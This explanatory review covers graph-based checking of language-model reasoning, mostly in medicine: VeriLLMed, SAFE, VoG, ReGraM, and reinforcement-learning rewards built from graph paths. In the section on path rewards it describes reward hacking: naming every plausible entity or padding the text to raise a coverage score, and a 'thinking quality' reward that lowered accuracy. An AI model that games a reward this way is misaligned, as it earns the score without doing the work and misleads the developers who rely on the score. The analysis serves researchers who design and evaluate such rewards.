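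The study used 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, chose an answer to each and wrote its reasoning as paths of medical entities rather than prose. The program linked the entities to iBKH much as MedReason does with PrimeKG, but with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. It also built reference paths from the shortest routes between the question's entities and the correct answer.

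VeriLLMed judges steps by the path rule, with one restriction on direction. It follows "parent of" links only from a broad category of disease to a narrower one. It follows "presents" and "resembles" links both ways. Reach(A, B) is 1 if such a path leads from A to B, and 0 if none does. With y* for the correct diagnosis and ŷ for the model's, the three errors are:

| Error | In words | In symbols |
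|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model leaves out M, an entity on a reference path that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's. | M ∈ V(Pʳ) \ V(Pᵍ), Reach(M, y*) = 1, Reach(M, ŷ) = 0 |
| Relation | The model steps from A to B, but no path leads from A to B. | Reach(A, B) = 0 |
| Branch | The model steps from A, which leads to the correct diagnosis, to B, which doesn't. | Reach(A, y*) = 1, Reach(B, y*) = 0 |

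V(Pʳ) is the set of entities on the reference paths and V(Pᵍ) the set on the model's paths. The backslash means "but not in".

#### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose a patient has a cough, an inflamed eye and tender bumps on the shins. The correct diagnosis is sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. The model answers "tuberculosis". The graph has six links, with double arrows for those that work both ways:

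- lung disease –parent of→ sarcoidosis
- lung disease –parent of→ tuberculosis
- lung disease ↔ cough
- sarcoidosis ↔ eye inflammation
- sarcoidosis ↔ shin bumps
- tuberculosis ↔ night sweats

The model writes two paths: cough → lung disease → tuberculosis, and shin bumps → tuberculosis. The checker would reach these verdicts:

1. Cough → lung disease passes. A path joins them, and both lead to sarcoidosis.
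2. Lung disease → tuberculosis is a branch error. "Lung disease" leads to sarcoidosis, but tuberculosis leads only to night sweats.
3. Shin bumps → tuberculosis is a relation error. From shin bumps, a path can reach sarcoidosis and eye inflammation, but it can't go back up to "lung disease" and down to tuberculosis.
4. Eye inflammation is a missing error. It leads to sarcoidosis but not to tuberculosis, and the model never mentions it.

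The third verdict is a false alarm, because tuberculosis is a known cause of tender shin bumps and this graph lacks the link. One-way links can also cause false alarms. If the model had written that sarcoidosis is a lung disease, the checker would have marked the step as a relation error, because "parent of" runs the other way.

The definitions also overlap. Xiang and colleagues say in the text that a branch error requires a valid path from A to B, but their formula omits this condition. A program that followed the formula would count the step from shin bumps to tuberculosis as both a relation error and a branch error. It would also count sarcoidosis itself as a missing entity, and so penalize the model again for getting the answer wrong.

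#### Which errors need the correct answer

Missing and branch errors both depend on y*, as reference paths do, so only the relation test would work for a new patient.

The definitions also limit what the checker can find when the model's answer is correct. A missing error requires an entity that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the model's, so none can occur when the two diagnoses are the same. A branch error can occur only alongside a relation error. If the model's reasoning enters a node that can't reach the diagnosis but still ends at the diagnosis, at least one later step must have no supporting path in the graph. The checker therefore has to rely on the relation test to find false steps behind a correct answer.

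When the answer is wrong, a branch error may be unavoidable. If a path starts at a finding linked to the correct diagnosis and ends at a diagnosis that can't reach it, some step must go from a node that can reach the correct diagnosis to one that can't, and the formula marks that step as a branch error. In the sarcoidosis case, the location of the error shows that the model went wrong in choosing between two lung diseases. This is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence of bad reasoning beyond the wrong answer itself.

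### Why a dense graph hides errors

Sarcoidosis can also cause night sweats. Adding this fact to the small graph removes all three errors, because night sweats now connect the two diseases in both directions. Eye inflammation can reach tuberculosis, tuberculosis can reach sarcoidosis, and shin bumps can reach both. The model's diagnosis is still wrong, but the checker finds no errors in its reasoning.

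Longer paths make the problem worse, as they do in UMLS. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hetionet, one of the graphs merged into iBKH. Hetionet's 11 node types form 66 possible pairs. Direct links join only 11 of those pairs, but two-hop paths join 50 and three-hop paths join all 66. VeriLLMed's definition of reachability sets no limit on path length.

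The links between diseases and symptoms in iBKH are very unevenly spread. Su and colleagues count 3,357 of them, exactly the number in Hetionet, so they are probably the same links. In Hetionet, they cover just 133 diseases and 415 symptoms, or about 25 symptoms per disease. These diseases share so many symptoms that almost every one can probably reach every other, which leaves few cases where a relation error is possible.

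Outside that group, the rule has the opposite fault, because about 19,100 of iBKH's 19,236 diseases would have no symptom links. A symptom could be linked to them only through a related disease or a broader category.

If VeriLLMed uses only the three relations it names, it has 14,429 links for 20,597 diseases and symptoms. Each link reduces the number of separate pieces in the graph by at most one, so there are at least 6,168 pieces. A correct step between two of them would count as a relation error. The same rule is therefore likely to miss errors about well-covered diseases and raise false alarms about less-covered ones.

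A builder could limit the number of hops or require particular relations. It would also help to give less weight to paths through highly connected nodes, as Himmelstein and colleagues do when predicting which drugs treat which diseases. None of these changes would supply the missing links.

### What developers found with VeriLLMed

Xiang and colleagues designed the tool around recurring errors, because developers told them that reading failures one at a time rarely revealed a pattern. The tool groups errors that lead to the same wrong entity, or that should have led to the same correct one. It also draws a map of the graph showing where errors cluster. Two developers who had helped design it each used it to look for a pattern, then tried to correct that pattern by adding worked examples to the prompt.

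One analysis looked at errors involving missing entities. GPT-5-mini got 75.8% of questions right in one region of the map, compared with 81.5% overall, and the missing entity there was often fever. Its wrong answers there were mostly infections, whereas the correct answers were more often immune or allergic diseases. Abdominal pain and headache showed a similar pattern. After the developer added examples in which such vague symptoms had a noninfectious cause, accuracy on the 530 questions rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

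The other developer looked at relation errors and found that many involved itching. The model tended to link itching to infections and skin diseases, while the reference paths linked it to autoimmune diseases and chronic diseases of other organs. Examples aimed at this pattern raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.5%. This was a separate run from the same starting point, so the two gains can't be added together.

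#### How much the gains show

The gains were about 15 more correct answers with the fever examples and 21 with the itching examples. Only eight of those 15 belonged to the fever pattern. The other seven or so could have come from worked examples helping in general, or from chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. Xiang and colleagues report no repeated runs and no comparison with unrelated examples, and they say these were "not controlled effectiveness studies".

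Both gains were also measured on the same questions in which the developers had found the patterns. The worked examples came from other questions, so the prompt didn't reveal any answers. But the developers chose those examples after seeing which of the 530 questions the model got wrong, and a correction designed around known errors will usually do better on them than on new questions. A prompt that discourages a model from diagnosing infections might also make it miss real ones. A fair test would use new questions and report the results for infections separately.

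Fever counts as a missing error only if the graph has no path from fever to the infection the model chose. Since fever is one of the most common signs of infection, many of those absent paths are probably gaps in the graph. The model may still diagnose infections too often, but a list of its wrong answers would show that without the graph.

Xiang and colleagues also interviewed two associate professors and four students, all with AI research experience, who hadn't worked on the tool. All six preferred it to their existing methods, and several wanted a graph with wider coverage. These interviews are good evidence that developers find the tool convenient, but they can't show whether it labels medical errors correctly. No clinicians marked the steps independently, so VeriLLMed's rates of false alarms and missed errors are unknown.

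### Comparing the verdicts with people's judgments

Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on FAITH, in which 20 UK clinicians rated answers to 16 questions and marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. The clinicians had marked 65% of the claims FAITH picked out (a precision of 0.65), and FAITH missed 41% of the claims they marked (a recall of 0.59). Some of its apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because the clinicians marked only one claim per answer. In 83.6% of the flawed answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, so a reviewer could use the scores to decide what to read first.

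*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides a larger set of labels. GPT labeled about 10,000 steps. Reviewers checked the labels against medical and biological references for every rationale with a wrong answer, but for only a sample of 100 questions with correct answers. False steps behind correct answers are therefore the most likely to still have a wrong label.

Reviewers also need a rule for errors that carry over from earlier steps, so that they label steps consistently. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* counts a step as a factual error if it makes or repeats a false claim, but not merely because an earlier step was wrong. If the warfarin rationale named CYP2D6 in its first two steps, both would be errors. The third step, that the warfarin level rises, would not count as an error, even though the only steps supporting it are false.

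A developer repairing the rationale would want to know about that dependence. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a program that first maps which steps depend on which others. It then checks factual claims against retrieved evidence and uses a logic solver to test whether the steps are consistent. With this map, a checker could report that the wrong enzyme is the source of the problem and list the conclusions that depend on it.

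VeriLLMed's three error types show where a path goes wrong in the graph, but not what kind of medical mistake the model made or how serious it is. *MedPRMBench* (2026) classifies errors into 14 types and four levels of severity, from minor to critical. Language models insert the errors into sound rationales, so the type and position of each are known in advance. Severity depends partly on how much the changed step matters for safety. VeriLLMed counts every error equally, so a rationale with two harmless errors looks worse than one with a single dangerous error.

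## Checking steps while the model is still answering

Most checkers work on a finished rationale. By then, if the model named the wrong enzyme in its first step, it has usually built the rest of the argument on that mistake. The alternative is to check each step as the model writes it:

1. The model writes one step.
2. The checker judges it.
3. If the step fails, the model receives the verdict, often with an explanation, and rewrites the step.
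4. If the step passes, the model goes on to the next one.

Suppose the model's first step is the false claim "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6." A checker that stops the model there also prevents the second step, which would probably have been about CYP2D6 too. Checking after the answer is finished can find the same error, but someone then has to redo everything that depended on it.

A false alarm does more harm during generation, when it changes the answer, than in a finished rationale, where a reader can dismiss it. Under the exact-triple rule, for example, the model would have to replace "So the level of warfarin in the blood rises" with something the graph happens to contain.

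Checking each step as the model answers is also slower. A model can write a four-step rationale in one call, but working step by step takes at least four calls and four checks, and each rejected step adds another call and another check.

Some systems use the graph while the model is still answering. *Graph-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) retrieves graph facts at each step, and a language model then judges whether the step is correct and whether the reasoning is complete. *FiDeLiS* (2024) uses a language model's deductions to guide the search along a graph path. *Decoding on Graphs* ties every step to a stored triple as the model writes it, so there is less to revise afterward, but the model can make few inferences that aren't already stored as triples.

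### SAFE: one triple per step

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a feedback loop to check reasoning steps as a model answers questions that come with ten passages of text, only some of them relevant. Each step must correspond to one triple, and the passages must support both its entities and its relation. A second model, the feedback model, takes the question, the passages and the steps so far, and returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error, and guidance on how to fix it.

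The feedback model sorts errors into four groups. The made-up examples below use the question "Where was the director of Film A born?", with passages stating that Jane Roe directed Film A and was born in Lyon.

| Group | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The step repeats an earlier one, adds nothing or leaves the path | Stating twice that Roe directed Film A |
| Attribution | The passages don't support the step, or it skips a link | Starting with Roe's birthplace before establishing that she is the director |
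| Logical | The relation doesn't follow, even if the entities appear in the passages | Inferring that Roe also wrote Film A |
| Final answer | The conclusion doesn't fit the steps | Answering "Jane Roe" |

The feedback model looks for procedural errors first, because a step that makes no progress isn't worth checking against the passages. Kwon and colleagues describe a final-answer error as a failure to reach the correct answer. But the feedback model doesn't have the correct answer to a new question, so it can test only whether the answer follows from the steps and is the right type. In one of their examples, its feedback said that the answer should be a film title. The answering model had given the director's name when it checked its own work.

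#### Building a small graph to clean the training data

To train the feedback model, Kwon and colleagues needed questions with sound reasoning behind them. They took questions from three public collections, 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to turn the relevant passages for each question into a small graph. The model extracted triples, then made as many as two more passes to find any it had missed. The procedure then merged different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States", and searched for a connected path to the official answer.

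They removed a question if the search found no such path. The share removed ranged from 2.6% in HotpotQA's training set to 14.2% in MuSiQue's validation set. Some of these questions were clearly faulty. One asked for the nationality of the director Mai Masri and gave "Lebanon" as the answer, although the passage called her Palestinian. Another depended on Lauren Bacall's marriage to Humphrey Bogart, but the passages mentioned only that they had starred in a radio series together.

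The procedure also removed good questions. One was which of two films had the older director, and the passages gave both birth dates. A missing path can therefore mean that the evidence is missing or that the extraction failed. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this, and they released the original data with their labels so that others can check the decisions.

They then prepared about 3,900 sound rationales and 7,600 damaged ones. To make each damaged rationale, gpt-oss-120b inserted an error of a known type at a known step, then wrote the matching diagnosis and guidance. Inserted errors may not resemble a model's natural mistakes, so they also trained a first version of the feedback model, studied where it failed, and added 848 hard cases. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. Cleaning the data mattered about as much, since adding 5,300 of the removed examples back into training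 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

#### Where the gains came from

The test used 1,000 cleaned questions from each collection. The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | No checking | Checks its own steps | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
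| Qwen 3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 8.8 points over no checking. The average gain is 7.3 points over whichever alternative worked better for each model.

Self-checking made four of the five models worse. The fifth, Llama, improved by 7.7 points, but in a smaller test of 300 questions, self-checking lowered its score from 66.3% to 56.7%. A model that misreads a passage while writing a step may well misread it again while checking the step.

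Training the feedback model on damaged rationales probably accounts for much of SAFE's advantage over self-checking, because the feedback model is a trained version of Qwen 3 8B. The untrained Qwen 3 8B scored 77.5% when it checked its own steps and 86.3% when the trained version checked them.

The feedback model may also be doing part of the answering. Llama scored 77.9% with a diagnosis alone and 85.4% with guidance alone, the same as with both. The five models started up to 14 points apart but ended within about two points of each other, as one would expect if the guidance often includes what the model should write next. Having the feedback model answer the questions by itself would show how much the loop adds.

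Stronger models gained less from SAFE. On 300 questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0% and of GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, or about ten more correct answers each. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with SAFE on MuSiQue, the hardest collection. The samples are too small to show whether the loop would still help today's best models.

#### What "verifiable" means here

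SAFE uses its extracted graphs to prepare training data. At run time, the feedback model checks each step against the passages rather than looking up a triple in a graph, so the triple is mainly a format that keeps each step short. The language model that extracted the graphs and the feedback model can both make mistakes.

The format is still useful, since a person can check a one-fact step against a passage much faster than they can check a paragraph of argument. But the accuracy figures count correct answers, not correct steps, so they don't show how often the feedback model passed a false step or rejected a true one. The model would probably also pass a false step that repeats an error in the passage.

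The loop can also fail after a correct verdict, as Kwon and colleagues saw when models did not follow accurate guidance. The researchers allow ten steps per answer and three retries per step, so one answer could take as many as 40 drafts and 40 checks. Storing the processed passages avoids repeating some of that work.

### Verify-on-Graph: revising the plan

Verify-on-Graph (VoG), which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoG*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, does consult a graph at run time. It checks a plan for finding the answer and revises that plan as evidence comes in. Papernotes' *VoG*, an unofficial summary of the paper, describes the procedure in more detail:

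1. **Plan.** A language model lists the steps it expects to need. For each one, it writes down what to look up and what it expects to find.
2. **Retrieve.** For the current step, the program chooses relevant relations in the graph and follows them to new entities.
3. **Check.** A language model compares the retrieved triples with the expected result, and a smaller trained classifier provides a second check.
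4. **Revise.** If they don't match, the first model rewrites the remaining steps.

A model might be asked which blood thinner fluconazole affects through a liver enzyme. It might plan to look up the enzyme that fluconazole inhibits first, and predict CYP2D6. If the graph returns CYP2C9 instead, the model rewrites the next step to look up the blood thinner that CYP2C9 breaks down, so the mistake doesn't carry into later steps.

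When VoG revises a plan, it chooses how much context to give the model: only the latest triples, those triples plus the relations available next, or the whole history. It chooses using a *multi-armed bandit*, a method that tries several options and gradually favors those that have worked best. The score for each revision depends partly on how well the new plan fits the evidence and whether several candidate plans agree.

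Papernotes gives the following exact-match scores, which are the percentages of answers that match the official answer. All three datasets contain general-knowledge questions. Think-on-Graph (ToG) and Plan-on-Graph (PoG) are earlier systems in which a language model explores a graph.

| Dataset | ToG with GPT-4 | PoG with GPT-4 | VoG with GPT-4 | PoG with Qwen 2.5 7B | VoG with Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
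| CWQ | 67.6 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 46.0 | 53.3 |
| WebQSP | 82.6 | 87.3 | 88.7 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| WebQuestions | 57.9 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 46.2 | 52.8 |

VoG outscored PoG by 7 to 9 points with the small Qwen model, but by at most 2.6 points with GPT-4. As with SAFE, the weaker model gained more.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using GPT-3.5, to see which mattered. Removing checking and revision lowered the score by 13.0 points on CWQ, 11.1 on WebQSP and 7.2 on WebQuestions. Always using only the latest triples, instead of letting the bandit choose, lowered it by 2.6 to 4.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking and revising rather than from the bandit.

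The check returns only "consistent" or "inconsistent", so a fact missing from the graph can trigger a revision just as a wrong expectation can. The model may then abandon a correct line of reasoning and switch to another simply because the graph has triples for it.

#### The cost of checking each step

Papernotes reports that VoG used only 57% as many tokens as ToG on WebQSP, because the plan kept the search narrow. In *Cite What You Explore*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted VoG and a later version of ToG to predict which new diseases patients would develop after leaving hospital. There, VoG used about a third more tokens than ToG, which doesn't verify what it retrieves. That figure is inferred from the paper's comparisons with its own system, BAR, which used about two thirds as many tokens as the adapted ToG and half as many as the adapted VoG. Whether step checking saves tokens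 seems to depend on how much pointless searching it prevents.

BAR also works in a loop of planning, searching and checking, but it limits the search for each patient. It first makes a prediction from the hospital record alone. It then allows a longer search if the predicted risk is close to 50%, and a shorter one if the record already clearly indicates high or low risk.

For one patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, BAR first proposed a direct link from slow blood flow in the heart to a blockage in the brain, but rejected it because the sources for it were weak. It then found a longer path through a clot in the heart to a stroke. GPT-4o judged 77% of BAR's citations relevant to the patient's risk on one set of hospital records and 74% on another, compared with 59% and 57% for the adapted VoG. Chen and colleagues note that the medical correctness of BAR's full reasoning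 hasn't been tested.

### When the graph returns nothing

A checking loop also needs a rule for steps that the graph can't settle. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, built a medical system that always produces an answer. It splits a question into as many as three parts and, for each part, selects up to 15 triples from PrimeKG. The number of triples it finds determines what happens next:

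| Triples found | Mode | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | KG-STRICT | From the triples alone |
| 1 to 9 | HYBRID | From triples that it proposes and a reviewer model approves |
| 0 | LLM-GUESS | From its general knowledge |

In HYBRID mode, the reviewer model scores each proposed triple from 0 to 1 and passes those that score at least 0.5. The main model gets up to two rounds to revise the others. The reviewer seems to improve accuracy a great deal. Averaging the published results for four sets of short-answer questions gives an accuracy of 45.5% with the reviewer and 33.2% without it. But on one set, the system did better without the reviewer (27.7% versus 20.8%), possibly because the reviewer rejected useful triples.

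Counting triples is a poor way to decide whether the graph can answer a question. PrimeKG probably has far more than 15 links for a drug as common as warfarin, so a question about it would usually trigger KG-STRICT mode, even if none of the selected triples contained the answer. The prompt for that mode calls for a direct answer based only on the triples and includes no option to reply that they are insufficient.

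#### Telling the user

In LLM-GUESS mode, the prompt has the model start its answer to one part of the question with "Based on general knowledge,". This warning is clear, but a later prompt has the model combine the answers to the parts into a "final, conclusive answer" and doesn't include an instruction to keep the warning. A doctor could therefore receive a confident paragraph without any sign that one essential claim came from the model's memory.

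The combining stage can also contradict the evidence, and a checker that stops before the final answer would miss this. In one published example, the triples and all three partial answers indicated interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder condition, but the system chose "chronic cystitis" from the options.

BAR handles missing evidence more openly. If it finds too little evidence or only weak evidence, it returns the prediction from the hospital record with an empty list of citations. It did this for 15.5% of predictions on one set of records and 19.8% on the other. Forcing the system to use the weak evidence made its predictions worse overall. Readers can easily overlook an empty list, but a language model can't drop it while rewriting the answer, because the program produces it. ReGraM's program could similarly attach the warning to the finished text.

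### Revising, abstaining or asking a person

How the system should handle a failed step depends on why it failed. If the graph contradicts the step, asking the model to revise it makes sense, because the model has a specific claim to correct. For example, the model might write that fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9 when the graph records that it inhibits the enzyme. If the graph lacks the fact, asking for a revision pressures the model to replace a true statement with one that will pass the check.

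Searching is a better response to missing evidence. Kwon and colleagues tested this by removing one essential passage from each question and training the feedback model to recognize the gap and write a search query. Accuracy rose from 44.9% without the search to 85.8% with it. The collection always contained the missing passage, so this is close to a best case. In law, the missing fact may not be in any database. If the record doesn't mention whether the defendant acted in self-defense, the system has to ask for that information.

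If the search finds nothing, the system can abstain, either from the whole answer or only from the step it can't support. Systems built to answer can be bad at abstaining. On a test where the right response was to reject all the options, ReGraM was correct 19.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the older system it was meant to improve on. Lee and colleagues suggest that confining the model to a small part of the graph pushes it toward the most plausible option there, and they plan to add an explicit way to abstain. They also warn against using ReGraM for real diagnoses without expert review.

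Abstaining also has a drawback, because the patient still needs a decision. When a mistake could do serious harm, the system should pass the case to a person, along with the unsettled step and a record of what it looked up. A pharmacist can deal quickly with "no source found for the claim that this new antifungal inhibits CYP2C9", but would have to start again if told only that verification failed. The builder also has to consider staffing when setting the threshold. If a hospital sent every case like BAR's unsupported predictions for review, its staff would have to review between one in seven and one in five cases.

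## Using graph checks to train models

Developers can also run graph checks during training, usually through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a practice question, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. If a rationale reaches "bleeding" through the wrong enzyme, it still gets the full reward, and training reinforces the false steps along with the answer. A *process reward* also scores the steps, but someone has to judge every step of thousands of rationales, and in medicine that person has to be an expert. A graph can replace this labor. If a program wrote the practice question from a path in the graph, that path already lists the facts a good rationale should use.

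Training also makes a checker's mistakes more harmful, because the model learns from them. If the graph lacks a true fact, the reward may teach the model to leave that fact out. If the check passes a certain kind of false step, the reward won't teach the model to stop writing such steps.

### Counting the words on a path

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, took their practice questions from the pipeline behind ICD-Bench, which writes each question around a path in a medical graph. Their reward has two parts. The answer reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path reward depends on how many words from the path's entities appear in the rationale:

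coverage = path words in the rationale / all path words

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + bonus

The bonus is 0.3 if the rationale contains at least two path words, so the path reward can reach 1.5. A penalty then reduces it if the rationale repeats itself. Before that penalty, the four extreme cases are:

| Answer | Path words named | Answer reward | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
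| Right | None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | All | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer that names every path entity therefore scores higher than a right answer that names none. Kansal and Jha used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one question with each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the spread, so a score of 0.5 matters because it is higher than 0.1, not because it is positive.

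A wrong answer probably rarely outscores a right one this way. A rationale that reaches the right answer will usually repeat some path words from the question, and once both rationales contain at least two path words, the wrong one can score higher only if its coverage is about 92 percentage points higher. Questions where every answer is wrong are probably a more common problem. Kansal and Jha generated two answers per question, so GRPO rewards the higher-scoring one and penalizes the other equally, however small the gap between their scores. If both are wrong, the model learns to write more like the one with more path words.

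#### What the formula ignores

The formula counts words from entities and ignores relations and their direction. The paper's outline of the algorithm mentions "verifying triples", but the published formula has no such step. In the earlier question about which blood thinner fluconazole affects through a liver enzyme, the path words are "fluconazole", "CYP2C9" and "warfarin". Each rationale below ends with the right answer, warfarin.

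| Rationale | Coverage | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin. | 3/3 | 1.6 |
| Fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9, which breaks down warfarin. | 3/3 | 1.6 |
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 or CYP2D6, whichever breaks down warfarin. | 3/3 | 1.6 |
| Fluconazole inhibits CYP2D6, which breaks down warfarin. | 2/3 | 1.2 |

Naming the wrong enzyme lowers the score by 0.4, as it should under a process reward. But stating the opposite of the drug's real effect doesn't lower the score, and neither does hedging between two enzymes. Because extra names carry no penalty, a model could raise its score on many questions by naming every plausible entity.

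Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. Kansal and Jha found that another reward they tried, for "thinking quality", often led to it. Half of that reward was for writing more than 20 characters, 30% was for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% was for numbered lists. When they combined this reward with all their others, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 55.21%, from 64.98% before any training.

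In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) closed some of these loopholes. Their model gets 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it earns a path reward only if the answer is right. They also subtract points for very long rationales, because a model can pad its text until it happens to mention the path's words.

Their path reward is 0.8 × coverage, plus 0.3 for at least two matches, with a maximum of 0.8. The maximum is meant to keep the answer more important than the path, but it also lets a rationale get the full path reward with only 62.5% coverage. Their reinforcement learning used two-hop questions, whose paths have three entities. If each entity is a single word, naming two of the three is enough. In the warfarin example, all four rationales would score 1.8, including the one with the wrong enzyme. The first entity is in the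 question and the last is in the answer, so naming the middle one, which is the part most worth checking, would add nothing to the reward.

### How much the graph contributed

For their main test, Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3 14B, an open model from 2025, on 24,660 questions with paths of one to three hops. They compared *fine-tuning* alone, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, on all the questions with fine-tuning on 19,660 of them followed by reinforcement learning with the graph reward on the remaining 5,000.

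The model trained with fine-tuning alone answered 75.95% of the 3,675 ICD-Bench questions correctly. The model also trained with the reward answered 83.62% correctly, or about 280 more questions. The gain was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although neither model had trained on paths that long. Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned from the reward to combine facts into longer arguments.

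The five-hop result rests on 225 questions, so a difference of 11.1 points is 25 answers. The trained model also did best on the five-hop questions, at 89.33%, which is odd if they are the hardest. The benchmark separately rates each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On level 5, the reward raised accuracy from 48.93% to 56.75%, a gain of 7.8 points, which is almost the same as the overall gain. The model seems to have improved fairly evenly, which fits a general benefit from extra training at least as well as a new skill at long arguments.

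#### Taking the path reward away

A fairer test of the graph is to keep the reinforcement learning and remove only the path reward. Kansal and Jha did this with the smaller Qwen3 8B, which scored 70.86% after fine-tuning alone. They also tried a more ordinary answer reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and tried skipping the fine-tuning.

| Training | Answer reward (right / wrong) | Answer reward only | Answer and path rewards |
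|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then 5,000 questions | 0.1 / −1 | 79.54% | 82.20% |
| Fine-tuning, then 5,000 questions | 1 / 0 | 79.46% | 68.03% |
| No fine-tuning, 5,000 questions | 1 / 0 | 69.36% | 67.51% |
| No fine-tuning, 10,000 questions | 1 / 0 | 67.56% | 64.24% |
| No fine-tuning, 24,660 questions | 1 / 0 | 70.18% | 68.41% |

In the best setup, rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 8.7 points over fine-tuning, and adding the graph-based path reward raised it another 2.7 points. In the other four comparisons, adding the path reward made the model worse.

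Kansal and Jha say the combination works because of the larger penalty for wrong answers. That explanation doesn't fit well with how GRPO works. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer matters, and that difference is 1.1 with one answer reward and 1.0 with the other. The two answer rewards should therefore train nearly the same model. They did without the path reward, scoring 79.54% and 79.46%, but the scores were 14 points apart when the path reward was added. Unless those two runs differed in some other way, the most likely explanation is that training with the path reward is unstable. The paper gives only one accuracy figure per setup, so a gain of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance.

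When the path reward was used alone after fine-tuning, accuracy reached 79.29%, about the same as when the answer was rewarded instead. Path coverage therefore carries useful information. But since such different rewards led to similar gains, some of the gain may come from the reinforcement learning stage itself. That stage changed all of the model's weights, while fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA that takes less compute. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to the added weights too, accuracy was only 66.75%. The main comparison, 75.95% against 83.62%, therefore combines the effect of the reward with the effect of training all the weights.

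#### One graph for everything

The training questions, the rewards and the test questions all come from the same graph. Kansal and Jha present this as a way to keep training and testing consistent. It also means an error in the graph would appear in all three, and a model that learned the error would score higher for it.

Kansal and Jha did check for simpler kinds of leakage. Most test questions share at least one triple with the training questions, but only 1% share a chain of three. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared triples and 78.4% on those with three, so the model wasn't just repeating chains it had seen. But even the questions with no shared triples came from the same graph and question-writing procedure as the training questions. They tested only on ICD-Bench. An exam written by doctors would show how much of the improvement comes from being better at medicine and how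 much from familiarity with this graph and its style of question. The same concern applies to their finding that the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest paths, since those general models (now well behind the best) had no training on such questions.

A developer can clean the graph before rewarding a model for following it. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) looked at the one-hop questions that a fine-tuned model still got wrong. A language model judged whether each failure came from a fact the fine-tuned model hadn't learned or from a faulty triple. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model extra training on the missing facts and removed or set aside the faulty triples. Reinforcement learning gave larger and steadier gains after this repair than without it. The repaired models scored 100% on the remaining one-hop questions, partly because some of the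 questions they had failed were no longer included.

### Training a model to judge paths

A developer can train a language model to judge paths instead of using a formula. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Brittleness and Promise*, with the version of UMLS that Gao's group had reduced to 107 relations. They hoped that judging a path would be easier than finding one, and that learning to judge paths would also make a model better at diagnosis.

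They took 326 notes on intensive-care patients, extracted the medical concepts in each and followed links from them for up to two hops. This produced 27,535 paths. A path counted as valid if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses, and as invalid otherwise. They turned the paths into five kinds of task:

- choosing the one valid path out of ten
- choosing the valid path out of two
- finding all the valid paths out of ten
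- predicting the next hop of a valid path
- completing a valid path

They then compared eight training methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods included imitating correct choices, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of two trained models, and imitating explanations written by a stronger model.

The next table shows how each model's best path judge scored when writing diagnoses for new patients. All scores are versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100.

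| Model | Path judging, before | Path judging, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after | Diagnosis, if trained on it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.34 | 85.03 | 21.10 | 12.98 | 22.71 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.82 | 77.24 | 5.73 | 15.93 | 22.19 |
| Gemma 7B | 26.99 | 84.43 | 22.50 | 22.17 | 20.74 |

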